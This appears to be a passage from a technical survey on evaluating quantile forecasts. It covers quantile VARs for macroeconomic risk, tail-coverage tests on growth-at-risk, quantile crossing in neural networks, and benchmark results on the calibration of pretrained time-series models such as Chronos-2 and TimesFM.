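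To forecast up to a year ahead, Surprenant drew a random quantile level for each equation and generated the next month's values with the coefficients at the nearest of the 100 levels. He repeated this for 12 months to produce one path, and many such paths give the forecast distribution. For one month ahead, this is the same sampling procedure as rearrangement, so it automatically puts crossed quantiles in order. He expects crossing to affect only a small region but reports no crossing rates.

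He compared the model with three ordinary VARs: one with constant volatility, one with GARCH shocks and one with stochastic volatility, whose log follows a random walk. He scored the forecasts with a CRPS that weights each quantile level τ by (2τ − 1)², which is 0.81 at the 0.05-quantile and zero at the median. Depending on the horizon, the quantile VAR was significantly better than the constant-volatility model for 25% to 50% of the series. It beat the GARCH model for about 25% and the stochastic volatility model for about 10%.

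The quantile VAR was significantly worse than the GARCH and stochastic volatility models for about 18% of the series one month ahead, and for 5% to 10% at longer horizons. Compared with stochastic volatility, it was significantly better for roughly as many series as it was significantly worse, though one month ahead it was worse for more series than it was better. Its gains over the other models were often above 10%, mainly for labour market series, while many of its losses were for price series. Recessions did not drive the results, since in recession months the quantile VAR was indistinguishable from each benchmark for 75% to 85% of the series.

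Surprenant also tested the forecasts on their own, more thoroughly than most earlier studies of growth had. In Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions at the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles, the forecasts generally avoided rejection for only 25% to 50% of the series, depending on the period and horizon. Rejections were more common at longer horizons, perhaps partly because the test's standard variance formula ignores the overlap between forecasts.

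Overlap between forecast periods is not a problem one month ahead. The band from the 0.05- to the 0.95-quantile passed the test of average coverage for almost half of the series, but Christoffersen's conditional coverage test, which also checks whether misses cluster in time, rejected it for more than 90%. Passing the average coverage test is also incomplete evidence that a forecast is valid. The test counts outcomes below and above the band together, so a forecast with 1% of outcomes below the band and 9% above it would pass.

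Surprenant concludes that quantile VARs are adequate tools for modelling macroeconomic risk, and the comparisons support this insofar as the alternatives were seldom much better. However, the results do not support treating the quantiles as correct conditional probabilities, because for most series a miss in one month helped to predict a miss in the next. Adding factors estimated from the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles of all 112 series reduced this clustering of misses, so the original models had left out some information that was already available.

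The higher rejection rate is probably partly due to sample size. Surprenant had 510 months of forecasts, while a typical study of GDP growth has around 100 quarters. Many growth forecasts that pass a coverage test might fail it with as many observations. He also used revised data, so real-time forecasts could have done worse.

### More countries and more models

Forecasters can gain tail observations by pooling countries. Clark et al. (2024), in *Investigating growth at risk using a multicountry nonparametric quantile factor model*, modelled 11 advanced economies together, using regression trees and a common factor shared across countries. Their model usually beat single-country quantile models in recursive forecast comparisons, which is consistent with estimation error in the tail being a large part of the problem.

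Pooling adds less information than the number of countries suggests, because recessions spread across borders. If the hits of any two countries on the same date have a correlation ρ, then N countries are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 24 countries and a correlation of 0.3, this is only about three.

Another option is to combine forecasts from several models, as *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* does for economic growth. Averaging keeps the quantiles in order if each model's quantiles are in order and the weights are the same at every level. If the weights differ between levels, the combined quantiles can cross. Suppose one model has quantiles of 0 and 1 at levels 0.05 and 0.25, and another has 3 and 4. A forecaster who uses the second model at level 0.05 and the first at level 0.25 issues a 0.05 quantile of 3 and a 0.25 quantile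 of 1.

Pinball loss is convex in the forecast, so averaging also limits the loss: the loss of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the models' losses. But averaging does not guarantee correct coverage. In the earlier model Y = μ + ε, the forecasts μ − 1.645 and −2.326 are both autocalibrated 0.05-quantiles, yet outcomes fall at or below their average only 3.8% of the time. A forecaster who combines models therefore has to check the coverage of the combination, even if every component has passed its own coverage check.

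### How much a few decades of quarterly data can show

Suppose the true hit rate of a 0.05-quantile forecast is 10%, twice what it should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a forecaster needs about 185 independent forecasts. For growth one quarter ahead, this means 46 years of outcomes, all outside the first estimation sample. For overlapping year-ahead forecasts with the hit correlations from the earlier example, it means about 110 years. If the true hit rate is 7.5%, the test would need almost 170 years of outcomes even for one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

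Low quantiles are also hard to estimate from so few observations. Surprenant cites a rule of thumb from Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji that a low quantile needs special methods for extremes if τn/d is 15 or less, where n is the number of observations and d the number of coefficients. The growth forecaster has two coefficients, so at the 0.05 level she would need more than 600 quarters to avoid these methods. The ratio is 1.9 in her first window of 76 observations, and would be only about 5 with all the quarters from 1973 to 2026.

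A coverage test with 100 independent forecasts would nearly always detect a true hit rate as high as 20%. A few decades of data can therefore rule out a very bad growth-at-risk forecast, but they cannot distinguish a good one from one that understates the risk by half.

Monthly indicators such as industrial production help, but by less than the number of months implies, because a recession that lasts three quarters provides nine monthly observations of a single episode. The extra months are more useful for learning how risk changes within a recession than for learning how often recessions occur.

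Corradi and colleagues recommend evaluating several quantile levels together because this gives their test more power. Most of the added power comes from levels such as 0.2 and 0.3, but a forecast can be correct at those levels and still be wrong further into the tail. Suppose growth follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a forecaster uses a normal distribution with the correct median and 0.3-quantile. Coverage at level 0.3 is correct, but 8.2% of outcomes, rather than 5%, fall at or below her 0.05-quantile.

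## Results for neural networks and pretrained time-series models

A few decades of quarterly growth data can support only very small models. Forecasters with more data often use neural networks, which can fit curved relationships and forecast every quantile level at once. The networks' quantile forecasts can still cross or be miscalibrated.

### Quantile outputs of a neural network

A neural network passes the predictors x through several layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, which produce a list of intermediate values h(x). The last layer then computes one forecast for each quantile level τ_k:

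q_k(x) = w_k′h(x) + b_k.

Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the pinball loss, summed over levels and training examples. The levels share h(x), but each has its own w_k and b_k. The gap between two neighbouring forecasts is

(w_{k+1} − w_k)′h(x) + b_{k+1} − b_k,

which can be negative for some x. Given h(x), the last layer is a linear quantile regression with h(x) as its predictors. The order is therefore certain only at the average of h(x) over the training examples, and only if training finds the exact minimum for the last layer. Forecasters usually stop earlier to avoid overfitting, so they lose even this guarantee.

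Some architectures enforce the order by forecasting the median and then adding or subtracting non-negative increments. If u_k is the network's output for level k, then

q_k = q_{k−1} + |u_k| above the median, and q_k = q_{k+1} − |u_k| below it.

For example, a median of 2.5 and outputs of 1.0 and −0.8 for the next two levels give quantiles of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.3. This constraint holds for every x, not only within the range of the estimation data. But an error in one increment also shifts every quantile beyond it, moving away from the median.

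### Pretrained models

A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network trained once on a varied collection of series. A user supplies the recent values of a new series and receives a forecast without estimating anything, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from Amazon, which has 120 million parameters and forecasts 21 quantile levels, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each future date. Its training loss is the pinball loss summed over these levels, with no penalty for quantiles that cross.

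Minimising the quantile loss pushes coverage towards each quantile's nominal level on average over the training collection, but not for any one series. A model can therefore have correct coverage over its training data and still be miscalibrated on a new dataset.

Not all pretrained models forecast quantiles directly. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a benchmark from November 2026, sorts them by output:

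- the parameters of a density, such as a mixture of Student t, normal and other distributions (Moirai 1.1);
- probabilities for a fixed set of bins (the original Chronos);
- quantiles at fixed levels (Chronos-2, TimesFM, TiRex);
- simulated future paths (Sundial).

Quantiles can cross only in models that forecast them directly, because quantiles computed from a single distribution or a single set of simulated values are always in order.

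### Crossing in stock-price forecasts

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, measured crossing in next-day forecasts for 12 stocks. They forecast each day's open, high, low and close prices at the quantile levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. They trained a separate small network for each stock on the first 70% of ten years of data, chose its settings on the next 15% and tested it on the last 15%, or about 370 days. They also tested eight pretrained models on the same days.

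For BMW, the network's quantiles crossed on 82% of test days. Across the 12 stocks, the rate ranged from 45% to 100%, and it was 100% for six of them. A day counts as crossed if any of the 32 pairs of neighbouring quantiles across the four prices crosses. If each pair crossed independently on 5% of days, 81% of days would have at least one crossing.

The rates are still high, perhaps partly because of the scale of the data. BMW's share price had a standard deviation of about €12.6 over the ten years, while the network's typical error was about €1.4. If errors are normal, the 0.4- and 0.5-quantiles are only €0.35 apart, or about 3% of the price's standard deviation. A network trained on price levels can easily make an error larger than that. Chronos-2 instead rescales each series by its own recent mean and standard deviation and was trained on millions of series, which may be why its quantiles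 rarely cross.

Yu and colleagues corrected the forecasts with their own method, which first repairs impossible prices, such as a high below the close, and then applies isotonic regression across the quantile levels. The table gives averages over the 12 stocks. Coverage error is the absolute difference between coverage and level, averaged over the nine levels.

| Model | Days with a quantile crossing | Pinball loss, before and after | Coverage error in points, before and after |
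|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 87.69% | 6.66, 6.56 | 6.56, 6.39 |
| TimesFM | 1.07% | 8.37, 8.33 | 4.16, 4.12 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.14% | 8.01, 7.83 | 2.33, 2.27 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.04% | 7.71, 7.68 | 1.90, 1.93 |
| Chronos | 0% | 7.79, 7.68 | 2.28, 2.18 |
| Kronos | 0% | 6.55, 6.55 | 7.64, 7.63 |

Correction removed every crossing and significantly lowered the networks' pinball loss for all 12 stocks. The quantile step could not have raised this loss, because sorting a crossed pair lowers the equally weighted loss and averaging moves the forecasts halfway to their sorted values. By convexity, averaging therefore lowers the loss too. Chronos had no quantile crossings to correct, yet its loss fell by about as much as the networks' did, so the price repair also contributed.

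The average loss depends heavily on one stock. Yu and colleagues measured the loss in each stock's own currency unit, so the London Stock Exchange Group, quoted at around 7,000 pence, accounts for about two thirds of the networks' total loss.

The correction hardly changed the networks' coverage. Coverage error fell significantly for one stock, Mercedes, and rose slightly for four others. For Meta, the corrected quantiles never crossed, but their coverage was still off by 16 percentage points on average. Among the pretrained models, Kronos, which was pretrained on financial data, had the lowest pinball loss but the worst coverage.

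Building the order into the network with non-negative increments gave an average loss of 6.96, higher than before any correction. But Yu and colleagues started this version from the original network's weights and kept its settings, although the outputs now meant something different. A network designed around increments from the start might do better.

### Three measures of calibration error

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 55 combinations of dataset and frequency from GIFT-Eval, a public collection covering energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. It uses quantile levels 0.1 to 0.9 and measures coverage error in three ways. The pooled error combines all forecast horizons before comparing coverage with the level τ. The per-horizon error compares them at each horizon and averages the absolute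 differences. The quantile-conditioned error also conditions on the forecast's value, so it measures departures from quantile autocalibration.

Pooling can hide the other two. At a given level τ, let r_h be coverage minus τ at horizon h, and let C_h be coverage at that horizon given the forecast's value. Then

|average of r_h| ≤ average of |r_h| ≤ average of E|C_h − τ|.

The first inequality holds because positive and negative errors can cancel across horizons. The second holds because r_h is the average of C_h − τ over forecast values, where errors can cancel too.

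If a 0.1-quantile has coverage of 14% one day ahead and 6% two days ahead, the pooled error is zero and the per-horizon error is 4 points. If high and low forecasts are equally common, and coverage is 28% for high forecasts and 0% for low ones one day ahead, and 12% and 0% two days ahead, the quantile-conditioned error is 10 points.

The table gives average errors for eight of the models, in percentage points:

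| Model | Output | Pooled | Per horizon | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Density | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
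| Sundial-Base | Simulated paths | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The per-horizon error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. Sundial's interval from the 0.1- to the 0.9-quantile should contain 80% of outcomes but contained only 40%.

Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, for example, had a pooled error of 0.8 points, but coverage was off by as much as 38 points at some hours of the day. When the same model forecast high air pollution, more than a quarter of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile. The forecasts move too far in both directions, which is the pattern of a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope below 1.

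Part of the quantile-conditioned error is noise. The benchmark estimates coverage given the forecast with an isotonic regression of hits on forecast values, which finds some pattern even in perfect forecasts. To measure this noise, the benchmark shuffles the records of hits between series in the same dataset and repeats the calculation. For TiRex, noise accounts for about half of the 3.7-point gap between the per-horizon and quantile-conditioned errors. The remaining gap was statistically significant for 65% of the model–dataset pairs that could be tested.

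Isotonic regression can detect coverage that rises with the forecast, a sign that the forecast moves too much, but not coverage that falls with the forecast, a sign that it moves too little. The many examples of overreaction therefore do not show that underreaction is rare.

The benchmark also tested four models at more extreme levels, on the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. At the 0.05-quantile, the per-horizon error was 3.3 points for Chronos-2 and 19.6 for Sundial. Chronos-2's error is smaller than those in the middle of the distribution, but it could mean a hit rate of 8.3% or 1.7% instead of 5%. Some of the error is due to chance, since even a perfect 0.05-quantile would have an average error of about 1 point with 300 independent forecasts.

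### Recalibrating the levels

A user can correct coverage without retraining the model by relabeling its quantiles. If 15% of past outcomes fell at or below the forecast 0.1-quantile, she treats later 0.1-quantile forecasts as 0.15-quantiles. Isotonic recalibration does this at every level and keeps the new labels in order.

The benchmark recalibrated the quantile labels on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested them on later ones, using the same 42 configurations. Recalibration reduced the per-horizon error for only 62% of model–dataset pairs. On average, it reduced the pooled error by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. Sundial, Chronos-T5 and TimesFM 2.5, which had the largest pooled errors, improved most.

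The same labels apply to every horizon and every forecast value, so if coverage at some level is too high at one horizon and too low at another, changing the label helps one and harms the other. The benchmark includes a proof that no such relabelling can bring the per-horizon error below half of the original gap between the per-horizon and pooled errors. In the traffic example, recalibration raised the per-horizon error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

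The results also depend on how the data are split. In the benchmark, drawing the calibration windows at random instead of from the earliest dates reduced the pooled error by 67% and the per-horizon error for 80% of pairs. A random split uses information from the test period, which a forecaster would not have in practice. The main results use a chronological split except in 11 of the 42 configurations, which have only one window per series. For these, the labels were fitted on some series and tested on others.

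### Two earlier assessments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared five pretrained models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, using six datasets ranging from heart rates to crime reports. The pretrained models' calibration error was generally close to or below 5 points, except on patent counts, where every model did badly. Their error was usually lower than that of ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals tended to be too wide.

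The two studies are easy to reconcile. Adler and colleagues relied mainly on the pooled error, and the later benchmark also gives pooled errors of about 5 points for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which are in both studies. That is good compared with ARIMA, but errors at particular horizons or forecast values could still be much larger.

Adler and colleagues also found that long forecasts are overconfident when a model produces them in stages and treats its earlier forecasts as data. Simulating many complete paths reduced this overconfidence, and models that forecast the whole period at once tended to be better calibrated. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in newer models, including TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. When the models treated their own median forecasts of other variables as known values, pinball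 loss rose and interval coverage fell. Allowing for the uncertainty in those forecasts reversed much, but not all, of this decline in performance.

The Chronos-2 paper evaluates coverage at more extreme levels, using intervals meant to contain 90%, 95% and 98% of outcomes. It compares Chronos-2 with other models that can forecast these levels on three collections of datasets, using coverage error and the weighted interval score, which also rewards narrow intervals. The paper reports that Chronos-2 was best in 23 of 24 comparisons, although two measures, three intervals and three collections give only 18 comparisons.

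This ranking does not show that the intervals are calibrated. In the November 2026 benchmark, Chronos-2 had a larger pooled error than TiRex, Chronos-Bolt and all the Moirai models. Both results may be right, because the two comparisons used different levels and competing models.

Ansari and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, evaluate their own model. *Beyond Accuracy* has five authors, one of whom works at Google, which developed TimesFM, but the study found no clear winner among the pretrained models. The November 2026 benchmark does not propose a forecasting model.

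### Out of sample after pretraining

A regression forecast is out of sample if it is for a date later than the estimation data. A pretrained model has a second estimation sample, the data its developers trained it on. If those data include the test series and dates, the model may have learned the outcomes it is supposed to forecast.

Removing the test series from the pretraining data may not be enough to make a test fully out of sample. Suppose a developer leaves out US GDP growth but includes industrial production, employment and other countries' GDP up to 2024. The model is still trained on closely related series that cover the 2008 crisis, so a test on growth in 2008 isn't fully out of sample. A stricter test uses only outcomes from after the pretraining data end.

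The studies deal with this problem to different degrees:

- Yu and colleagues give a clean separation for Kronos, whose pretraining data end in June 2024, while the test period starts in January 2025. TabPFN, another of their models, learned only from artificial data.
- Adler and colleagues chose datasets that, to their knowledge, the models had not seen. The exception is a set of retail sales in the pretraining data of Moirai 2.0 and YingLong.
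- The November 2026 benchmark calls its forecasts zero-shot because nobody tuned the models further on the test datasets. This does not exclude overlap with the original pretraining data.

Chronos-2's pretraining data include collections called Electricity, KDD Cup 2018, M4, Solar and Temperature-Rain, and GIFT-Eval has datasets with the same names. This makes Chronos-2's GIFT-Eval results weaker evidence of how it performs on new series, although matching names do not prove that the model saw the test dates.

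Ansari and colleagues trained a version of their model only on artificial series. On GIFT-Eval, it reduced quantile loss by 49.1% relative to a simple seasonal forecast, compared with 50.1% for the version trained on real and artificial data. This indirect check suggests that overlap between the training data and the benchmark explains little of the model's accuracy. It does not measure coverage, which could have changed more.

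Public test collections can also lose their value even when the training and test data don't overlap. Ansari and colleagues compared learning rates and other settings on the same three collections they used to rank the final model. If developers choose settings this way, the reported results are partly in sample, as they are when a forecaster tries 20 models and publishes the best.
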